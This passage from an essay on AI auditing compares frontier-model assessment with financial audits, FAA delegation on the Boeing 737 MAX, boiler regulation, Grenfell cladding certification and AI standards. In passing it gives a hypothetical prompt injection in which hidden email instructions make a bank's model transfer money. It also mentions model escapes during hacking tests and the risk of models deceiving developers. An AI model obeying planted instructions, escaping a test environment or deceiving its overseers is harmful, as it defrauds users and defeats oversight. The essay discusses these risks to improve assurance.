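Andersen risked the whole firm for one of its many clients, which looks irrational for the firm but may have been rational for the partner who handled that client. A partner with one very large client may lose most of his income if that client leaves, while he shares the damage from a scandal with his colleagues. For him, *B* is large and *L* is only part of what the firm stands to lose. This is one possible reading of a single case, but it suggests that penalties must reach the people who sign the reports.

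### What the remedies cost and how well they work

Independent assignment and pooled funding are the most far-reaching reforms, because they take away the client's power to choose and dismiss its assessor. Gujarat provides good evidence that they work when combined with re-checks. However, someone must run the pool and set the fee, and a fee that is too low encourages assessors to do less thorough work. An assigned assessor may also know less about the client than one the client would have chosen.

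Pooling the funding or paying assessors regardless of the result does little if the client still chooses the assessor. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. An agency paid this way has less reason to inflate the current rating, but it still wants the next contract.

Rotation limits how long an assessor can profit from one client. In Gujarat, auditors filed false reports even though a three-year limit already applied. Firms also choose their next assessor, so a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. Each new assessor must learn the client's business from scratch. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it.

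Re-checks directly raise the chance of detection, but they add the cost of doing part of the work twice and require something that two assessors can measure independently. Outside certification, a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Good pay and a real chance of detection seem to work best together.

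A ban on consulting for assessed clients removes the kind of side business that made New York's garages lenient. The United States restricted such work for financial auditors after Enron. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls the double role of auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest in AI as well. But a ban reduces assessors' income and their contact with the technology, and clients still pay for their own assessments. An assessor that gets most of its fees from one client still can't afford to lose that client.

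A public overseer of auditors can make bad audits both more likely to be caught and more heavily punished. In the US, this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body created by law in 2002, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still hire their own auditors. Gujarat's regulator could also ban auditors, but false reports were common anyway. An overseer therefore needs its own evidence of audit quality, which again requires re-checks.

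### Who should pay for AI assessment?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most organisations that assess frontier AI. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may become rubber stamps. They want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence.

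The small number of developers makes the incentive problem worse. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If an assessor's only clients were the six companies that signed the White House accord, and all paid the same amount, each would provide about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that assessors could take on other kinds of clients. A higher threshold is realistic, but it should come with a higher chance of detection, by the reasoning in the laboratory example.

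Even an assessor that takes no fees from a developer needs access to its next model, and Brundage and colleagues note that this access depends on staying on good terms with the developer. An assessor funded entirely by charity can therefore face the same temptation as a paid one to go easy on the developer. Pooled funding will not solve this unless developers also lose the power to withhold access after a bad report.

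Brundage and colleagues list several alternative payers:

- **Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate assessments. But they care about the losses they cover, and some are starting to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.
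- **Business customers** in high-stakes sectors want products that work. They have less reason to pay for tests of dangers to bystanders, or of models that a developer uses only internally.
- **An industry levy** spreads the cost, and even a small one could pay for far more assessment than exists now. If an industry body ran it, however, the few developers under assessment could control the budget.
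- **A pool run by a regulator** is closest to what worked in Gujarat, especially if a compulsory levy pays for it. It depends on a regulator that is competent and free from political pressure.

The last option has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from measuring pollution at textile plants. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work, including computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that more data or computing power may make important audits possible even when companies resist giving access to their models. A well-funded assessor might therefore depend less on the developer's goodwill.

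Random assignment is harder because there are few assessors to draw from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. These groups also specialise, so a random draw could send experts on deception to test for biological risks. A regulator could instead choose from the groups qualified for each task. The assessor would still be independent as long as the developer could neither pick nor dismiss it.

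Frequent rotation would waste scarce expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an auditor of a frontier AI company surely would. A strict ban on people with industry ties would also shrink the pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but letting recent employees do narrow technical work under them. They also report that making lead auditors sign their findings has improved financial audits. Requiring signatures would cost little and would address the problem of the partner with one big client.

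Re-checks suit AI better than the other remedies. There are so few developers that a second team could repeat a sample of tests at every one of them each year. Pollution changes between visits, but a developer can keep an unchanged copy of a model, so the second team can test the same model the first team tested. This would expose an assessor who misreported results or skipped tests, but not a flaw in a test that both teams used.

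Brundage and colleagues recommend an overseer modelled on the PCAOB, and suggest it could inspect audits by methods such as repeating them with the same access the auditors had. Its staff would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors. Developers could set up a voluntary pool sooner than governments could create such a body, but a developer that can leave the pool after a bad report can still, in effect, fire its assessor.

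## Can outsiders assess what only the maker understands?

An honest, well-paid assessor can still pass a dangerous product because it doesn't understand how the product works. The people who understand the product best usually work for the maker. The US aviation regulator deals with this by letting manufacturers' own engineers do much of the checking on its behalf. That arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

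### How the regulator delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every US-made aircraft design before it enters service. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA decides whether it does. The FAA has too few experts to examine everything itself, so the law lets it delegate checks to qualified people outside the agency, which it has done for more than 50 years. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes this system, based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

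The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up a programme that authorises whole companies instead. Boeing chose, managed and paid about 1,500 representatives, but they acted for the FAA when they checked a design. They dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, an arrangement meant partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency.

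The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 or 45 staff, depending on the count. By the higher count, 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff assigned to it.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep critical or novel ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The House committee takes these numbers from a timeline by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020).

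Brundage and colleagues cite the House report for their claim that certification of 96% of the aircraft's parts was delegated. But the report counts delegated tasks on the MAX, not parts, so 87% is the safer figure. The report's 94% figure is the share of certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018.

### The software that pushed the nose down

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it unstable in some critical situations, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, and push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets oncoming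 air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

In June 2016, some Boeing engineers discussed how wrong sensor data might affect MCAS and asked whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. According to the House committee, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not deal with them adequately. Boeing also redesigned MCAS that year, giving it more power over the aircraft, but did not repeat several tests it had run before the redesign.

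Little of this reached the FAA in a usable form. Boeing described MCAS unclearly to some officials and only briefly to others. The FAA at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated that review to Boeing. Several times, Boeing's representatives raised problems with the MAX inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a faulty sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, a new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

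Neither Boeing nor the FAA immediately told pilots that MCAS existed, and the FAA removed a reference to it from a draft emergency directive. In January 2019 the agency began its first detailed analysis of the software. Its draft report found that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March, when another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

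### Why the FAA missed it

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international review panel also criticised the FAA's poor awareness of what MCAS did. The House committee draws on that panel's work to argue that FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known the details.

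The FAA planned to keep the risky parts for itself, but it relied on Boeing to understand MCAS well enough to know that it should not delegate it. After the FAA delegated the work, its engineers were less involved and had even less chance to discover the mistake.

Checking Boeing's work afterwards did not make up for this. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA engineers and safety specialists warned that audits done months or years later were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had their members' jobs to protect, but the FAA did fail to catch the problem with MCAS before the first crash.

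Some representatives also reported pressure. When Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, 39% of the more than 520 who responded believed they had experienced "undue pressure", and 80% of those said it had happened more than once. Only about a third of the representatives took part, so the figure for the whole group could be higher or lower, and the survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision.

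More knowledge at the FAA might not have been enough, because an assessor also needs the authority to act on the dangers it understands. In two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on Boeing's 787, FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour.

The FAA's draft finding of compliance suggests that the MAX was a case of a means-ends gap, in which an unsafe aircraft could meet the criteria. The House committee criticises a culture that equated compliance with safety. But an agency that doesn't understand a system also can't reliably judge whether the system meets the criteria.

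### The case for delegation

There is a serious argument for delegation. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because aircraft have become more complex and manufacturers' employees know their own products better than any official could. Forty-five people could not do the work of 1,500, and if the FAA tried, it might examine everything superficially.

Aviation's safety record also seems to support delegation. Two months before the first crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In May 2019 the acting head of the FAA was still citing one death in 90 million flights.

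However, that record covers only US airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Much of the improvement also came before the FAA completed its move to company-wide delegation in about 2009. Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under the new programme, and regulators grounded both.

The 787 had a similar problem earlier. Its lithium batteries caught fire in early 2013, and US accident investigators concluded that Boeing had ignored the worst effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review. The two cases suggest that delegation is least safe for new features, which are also the hardest for outsiders to understand. They are not enough to show that delegation is unsafe in general, because both aircraft came from one company and the House committee did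 not investigate other manufacturers.

### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but restricted it. According to Brundage and colleagues, the act limits self-certification of safety-critical systems and gives whistleblowers more protection. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that it also lets the FAA impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* gives the findings of an expert panel, set up under the act, that has since reviewed delegation at makers of large aircraft.

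Larger fines were needed. Boeing paid a total of $1.21 million to settle two cases involving undue pressure, while its gross profit in 2018 alone was nearly $20 billion. An earlier settlement, in 2015, cost Boeing $12 million and required the two heads of its delegated unit to stop advocating for the company.

Problems with the FAA's oversight of Boeing continued after the crashes. Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, according to a Senate Commerce Committee inquiry. The tests were for the MAX's return to service, when scrutiny of Boeing was at its height. A separate whistleblower report from the committee describes an FAA investigation into continuing pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. In 2021 the inspector general was still telling the FAA to develop a risk-based approach to overseeing delegation, according to AIN's *Transportation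 IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

### How other fields build competent assessors

A laboratory that tests many firms' products can learn about hazards that any one firm rarely meets, so outsiders don't always know less than makers. Brundage and colleagues observe that expertise in product testing therefore concentrates in laboratories, since manufacturers would find it expensive to build the same skills themselves. A few large organisations dominate product testing because they can spread the cost of staff, equipment and accreditation over many kinds of product.

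An assessor doesn't always need to understand the whole product. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems, and a single successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the tester may have missed a way in.

Other professions also check individuals. Medicine and law have long required their members to prove their competence regularly, and in some fields only qualified people may use a title such as chartered surveyor. Professional bodies can also set codes of conduct. Such a code might have helped at Boeing, where the representatives had technical knowledge but no duty to pass on their concerns. If an engineer can lose her licence for hiding a hazard, she has a reason to speak up that her manager can't easily override.

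In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what a similar profession for AI would need. They interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each the job requires and about who should certify assessors. Some also feared that certification would not make assessors' work more consistent or effective.

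Fifteen interviews can't represent a whole field. People who already do this work may gain from recognised credentials, so their doubts about credentials are more persuasive than their support. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, because an expert on AI in finance may know little about social media. Frontier AI would need its own track for the same reason.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) argues that the people who build systems, as well as those who assess them, need a basic knowledge of assurance. It warns that serious accidents may result when knowledge gets lost or isolated inside an organisation, as can happen in aerospace. The engineers' worries about MCAS, for example, did not reach the people who needed to know about them.

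Accreditation bodies have to decide how strict their requirements for certifiers should be. The CDEI wants them strict enough to ensure competence and impartiality, but not so strict that they keep out start-ups with better methods. It also wants schemes to be able to remove certifiers that perform poorly. Both are hard in AI, because an accreditation body needs an agreed measure of good work and the methods are still developing. Food safety testing, by contrast, has more than a century of research behind it.

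### How today's AI assessors compare

Independent assessment of frontier AI is a tiny field by aviation's standards. An estimated few hundred people do it full-time, fewer than Boeing's 1,500 representatives. If there are 300, dividing them equally among the six companies that signed the White House accord would give each company 50, close to the size of the FAA office that missed MCAS. METR and Apollo Research are each about that size or smaller, and they work with several developers.

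Comparing headcounts makes the two cases look more similar than they are. The FAA's staff could refuse to approve an aircraft, whereas an AI assessor usually works under a private contract. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Most outside assessments rely on public information and released products, without any inside access.

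Other organisations add some capacity, each with its own limits:

- **Government institutes**, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, don't depend on developers' fees. But government agencies often can't match private salaries or keep their specialists, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight.
- **Commercial firms** can grow faster if customers or the law create demand. Irregular, a security company, evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Large certifiers such as BSI have experience of running schemes, but they still need people who can test frontier models.
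- **Notified bodies** are organisations that EU countries designate to assess products under EU law. For high-risk products, they review the design and carry out tests. The number of notified bodies says little about capacity for AI, since a body that is good at assessing radio equipment may have nobody who can examine a language model.

In one respect, AI assessors are better placed than the FAA was. Boeing's engineers knew what they had designed MCAS to do. AI developers train their models instead of specifying each behaviour, so they too must run tests to learn what a model can do. An outside team with equal access and enough computing power and time could discover a dangerous ability before the developer does.

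That advantage disappears if the assessor can use only the public version. The table lists some of the kinds of access that Brundage and colleagues say an auditor might need, with the questions each could help to answer.

| Access | Question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| The released model | How does the system behave with its safeguards on? |
| A version with few safeguards | What could it do if the safeguards failed? |
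| The ability to train the model further | Could someone bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss? |
| The model's internal workings and written reasoning | Did it behave well for the right reasons? |
| Training records and system logs | Is the tested model the one now in use? |
| Staff interviews, internal reports and approval emails | Did anyone raise a concern that managers dismissed? |

The last two kinds of access would have mattered most in the MAX case. Records of changes could have alerted the FAA to the 2016 redesign, and conversations with engineers could have revealed their worries about repeated activation. Tests of a finished AI model can't replace this information, because they don't show what the developer knows but hasn't disclosed.

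Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, accept less without checking and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 the best existing practice reached only the first level, and the third and fourth were not yet feasible.

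The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain from more auditing. Even so, the co-authors rate their own field's best work at the bottom of the scale, which makes the judgement more credible. Practice may have improved since then under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups, but these cover only OpenAI, which also chose the groups.

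For now, outsiders can credibly show that a particular model has a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, but they have a much weaker basis for certifying that a company has found and controlled its serious risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialisms, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They also suggest that several groups could share an audit when no single group has all the necessary skills.

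Product testing suggests that demand can eventually produce enough qualified laboratories, though it often took a legal requirement to get every manufacturer to use them. Building a profession of AI assessors the same way will probably take years. Developers could close part of the kind of information gap seen with the MAX much sooner, by telling assessors about every significant change to a model after testing and by letting any employee speak to assessors without going through a manager.

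## What makes a standard worth certifying against?

A standard is worth certifying against only if meeting it makes harm less likely, and writing one that does this requires knowing what causes the harm. If the criteria have little to do with the danger, even an honest, well-paid and expert assessor can approve something dangerous.

### Three kinds of criteria

Suppose a regulator wants to stop steam boilers from exploding. It could set a standard for a measured property of the product, by requiring every boiler to withstand one and a half times its working pressure in a test. It could prescribe part of the design, such as a minimum distance between rows of rivets. Or it could require every factory with a boiler to have a management system, made up of a maintenance policy, a responsible manager and a yearly review.

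| Criterion | What a certificate shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured property | The tested item had the property under the test conditions | How it performs in other conditions |
| Prescribed design or procedure | The maker followed a set method | Whether the method prevents harm in this product |
| Management system | The organisation has a process for handling risk | How safe any particular product is |

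A standard can require a measurable outcome and let makers decide how to achieve it. The CDEI points to aviation, where performance-based requirements work this way. But this approach works only if the outcome can be measured. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law review article, contrasts air pollution, for which regulators can set numerical limits, with AI, whose risks often don't fit a simple metric.

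A prescribed design is easier to check, but it can keep an outdated method in use. The CDEI observes that a more detailed certification may have a shorter useful life. Management standards can last longer and fit almost any company, largely because they specify so little about the product.

### Steamboats: inspection without criteria

The United States government required steamboat inspections before it had useful criteria for them. In April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle*, near Cincinnati, killed 151 people. Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation, which required inspectors to examine steamboat boilers twice a year.

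The law didn't specify what the inspectors should look for. Boat owners paid them $5 per inspection, their only income from the job. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) says that many inspections were superficial or fraudulent, and that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

Some of the necessary knowledge already existed. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to study boiler explosions, and had blown up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. Their report appeared in the institute's journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

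In 1852 Congress tried again. The new law required inspectors, now paid by the government, to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and it capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. Boats also needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering, and an adequate supply of water to the boiler.

Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s. After accounting for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no detectable effect, but the 1852 law did. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged about 63% less than expected from the earlier pattern. A simple before-and-after comparison misses this difference between the laws because the rate fell after both. Their figures imply about 23 explosions per billion person-miles in the five years before 1838 and 10 in the five years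 after, and a drop from about 8 to 2.4 around the 1852 law.

This evidence comes from the first draft of a working paper and covers only 36 years. The improvement in safety also can't all be attributed to the pressure test, because the new law changed who paid the inspectors, and better water pumps had spread shortly before the law. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than federal regulation did.

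### The boiler code

Boilers on land continued to explode. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites insurance records showing that 170 US boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Massachusetts and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler about three months earlier, and investigators blamed a hidden defect.

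Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, then wrote a code for the whole country. The 1914 edition was 114 small pages long. Most US states later made the code law.

The code's rules addressed known ways for a boiler to fail. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a history of pressure vessels, explains that rivet holes concentrate stress in the metal, so the code set a minimum distance between rows of rivets. Operators who wanted more power ran boilers above their intended pressure, so the code defined a maximum working pressure and set minimum capacities for relief valves. It also limited the pressure in certain cast-iron parts to 160 pounds per square inch.

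By about 1970, explosions of this kind had fallen to effectively zero in the United States, according to Thomson. Boilers had meanwhile become much harder to build. Nineteenth-century boilers typically ran at no more than 10 atmospheres, while those in modern power stations run at about 160.

We can't attribute the whole decline to the code, because a lot else changed. Makers replaced rivets with welds and used better steel. In the 1930s and 1940s, inspectors began using gamma rays and dyes to find cracks. Insurers also inspected the boilers they covered. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (Fitch, c. 1916) reports that boiler inspections found 1,685,920 defects in ten years, just over a tenth of them dangerous. Insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspections. There was no comparison group without the code, and the 1838 law shows how easily a useless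 rule can appear to work when a technology is already improving.

Even a good test misses some causes of failure. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, warns that cracks in lap seams, where two boiler plates overlap, are invisible from outside and that most pressure tests miss them. A badly performed test can make the cracks worse.

### Grenfell Tower: a panel is not a wall

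On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's new cladding panels had a certificate, even though they had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) explains how such a dangerous product got a certificate.

Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or, as at Grenfell Tower, fold them into trays called cassettes and hang them on rails. Arconic, the manufacturer, knew from its own fire tests that the cassettes performed far worse, but concealed this from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products. In 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered both forms and described the panels as Class 0, a British rating for surfaces that do little to spread fire.

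The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately misled the market, but it also blamed the BBA for incompetence and for being too willing to accommodate its customers. The certificate had a symbol-substance gap because it extended one form of the product's good result to another form that had done badly.

Class 0 also had a means-ends gap, because it depended on small-scale tests of a panel, while a real wall also contains insulation and a cavity through which flames can climb. Even an accurate Class 0 rating could not show that a wall was safe, but many people in the building industry took the rating to mean that a panel was suitable for tall buildings.

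Laboratories can also build a large section of wall and set fire to it, but the result applies only to the combination of materials tested. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, passed such a test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it didn't mention in its marketing. The test wall also had a different outer panel from the tower's. Celotex still sold the insulation as suitable for tall buildings.

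The inquiry recommended that certificates include the supporting test results, and that manufacturers disclose a product's full testing history to the certifier. The second matters more, because a reader who sees only the successful tests can't tell what the manufacturer left out.

### A model is not a product

An AI model is like a cladding panel in that other companies build it into something larger. Those companies give the model instructions and documents, connect it to tools and decide what it may do without approval. Each of these choices can change how the model behaves and how much damage it can do.

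Suppose a developer tests a model as a chatbot, and it reliably refuses to help with fraud. A bank then connects the model to its email and payment systems. A criminal sends the bank an email with hidden instructions to transfer money, and the model follows them. The developer's test result was accurate, but the model had no access to email or payment systems during the test. The bank needs a test of its own product, with the tools and permissions it will have in use.

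Testing only finished products would be wasteful, though. If a model has a dangerous ability, one thorough test can reveal it to thousands of companies that build on the model. A model's certificate should therefore state which version the assessor tested, with which safeguards and tools, and which uses the results apply to. Mueller and Yoo propose a standard format for this information, because developers' current disclosures vary widely and often lack the detail other companies need to add their own safeguards.

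### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to deal with those risks and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must run internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

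The standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it doesn't limit how often an AI system may fail. One company with a customer-service chatbot might accept a harmful answer in every 1,000 conversations, while another accepts one in every 100,000. Both can earn the certificate if they follow their procedures and can justify their decisions. A company can also certify only part of its business, so a customer should check what the certificate covers.

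Good management can still prevent accidents. A management standard can require a company to have a procedure for passing on concerns like those Boeing's engineers had about MCAS. An auditor can check that the procedure exists and that staff use it, but staff can follow it correctly and still fail to recognise a danger.

AI has more management standards than tests of safe behaviour, perhaps because it is easier to agree on how a company should organise its work. Mueller and Yoo note that the joint ISO and IEC committee has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, mostly on management, basic concepts and terminology.

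### Europe's delayed standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its official journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

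In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to try to finish by the end of 2026, which included letting some drafts skip a final vote. The first draft to reach public consultation was on quality management, so it too concerned how a company organises its work.

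One reason for the delay is that the committee couldn't simply copy existing international standards. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in a 2024 brief that the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas international standards often focus on risks to the organisation's objectives. For example, a company could manage the risk of a lawsuit well and still treat job applicants unfairly.

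The technology has also been hard to define. Mueller and Yoo recount that EU lawmakers first designed the AI Act around systems with a single use and had to revise it after ChatGPT was released. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on standards in other industries, gives two broader reasons why AI standards have been slow to emerge. People don't agree on a definition of AI, and a standard for one kind of system may soon be obsolete or may not suit other uses.

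The original schedule was also ambitious. Narayanan and colleagues report that a new OSHA workplace standard can take 10 to 12 years. Skipping a vote may save months, but standards writers would still have to develop any missing test method.

### Should private bodies write the standards?

Mueller and Yoo argue that private bodies should write AI standards through open processes that seek consensus, and that companies should be free to decide whether to adopt them. They call this a "second-best" approach because they expect it to work better than government regulation, though not perfectly.

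Part of their case is that regulators struggle to hire AI experts, because new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector. Competition can also reveal which standard works best. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local wireless networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. If a government had made Bluetooth compulsory, people would have been stuck with the worse technology.

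Private bodies may also adapt faster. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations, and a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have used a threshold of 10²⁶. Within months of the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, unlike the pressure in a boiler, which strains it directly.

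Companies might choose weak standards or ignore them, but Mueller and Yoo argue that companies also fear regulation, lawsuits and public anger. A court may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care, which gives companies a reason to adopt one.

A deeper objection is that nobody yet agrees on how to verify that a powerful AI system is safe, so experts may have no sound method to standardise, whoever employs them. Mueller and Yoo partly accept this, warning that premature standards may give "only the illusion of safety or security". Their example is a set of internet standards that ISO planned in advance with many governments' backing. It lost to simpler protocols, which a rival body approved only after developers had shown that the protocols worked.

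That example is less helpful for safety. Engineers can quickly test whether two computers can exchange data, but a useless safety standard may seem to work for years if the accident it should prevent is rare. Companies that choose between safety standards may also prefer the cheaper one, because their customers can't see the difference. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some standards cost companies money without immediately benefiting them.

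The boiler code supports only part of their argument. Private experts wrote it and volunteers still maintain it, but it did not remain voluntary. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted parts of it by law, which some manufacturers fought. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes a 1914 letter in which John C. Parker, an engineer in the boiler industry, protested against state control of boiler design and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. People like Parker could have ignored a purely voluntary code.

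Private standards bodies also need rules that protect people outside the industry. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of the participants. Even if most of those groups object to a proposal, the body could still declare a consensus. Requiring agreement within each category of participants could prevent this.

### Where AI criteria could start

Leveson (1994) compared boilers and software in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*. She wrote that computers had caused few accidents by then because engineers had been cautious about letting them control dangerous equipment, but that caution was already fading as the economic benefits became clearer.

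Engineers understand the causes of some AI failures well enough to write useful criteria. To prevent more escapes like those of 2026, a standard could require that a model have no internet connection during a hacking test, and an assessor could check this by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The standard could also limit who can copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Like a rule setting the minimum distance between rivets, these rules are narrow and easy to check, and each addresses a known cause of failure.

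Other dangers are more like boiler explosions in 1838, in that no agreed test can rule them out. One is that a model will deceive its developers. A certificate saying it won't would be worth little. An assessor could instead publish what it tested and what it found, without awarding a pass.

Governments could also pay for research into these dangers and get the results to the people who write and apply standards. In 1849 the US Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study, then about ten years old, and printed 10,000 copies. Congress passed the more effective steamboat law three years later.

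## How much can testing prove before release?

A boiler inspector can raise the pressure above its working level, so a short test gives evidence about years of normal use. Software can rarely be tested this way. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that programs fail when particular events coincide, not when some measurable stress gets too high. An assessor who knows nothing else about a program can only run it many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. This takes an enormous number of runs if the failures are rare but disastrous.

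### The rule of three

Suppose an assessor runs a system *n* times and it never fails. If the chance of failure on each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The assessor wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean record becomes an unlikely fluke, say a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

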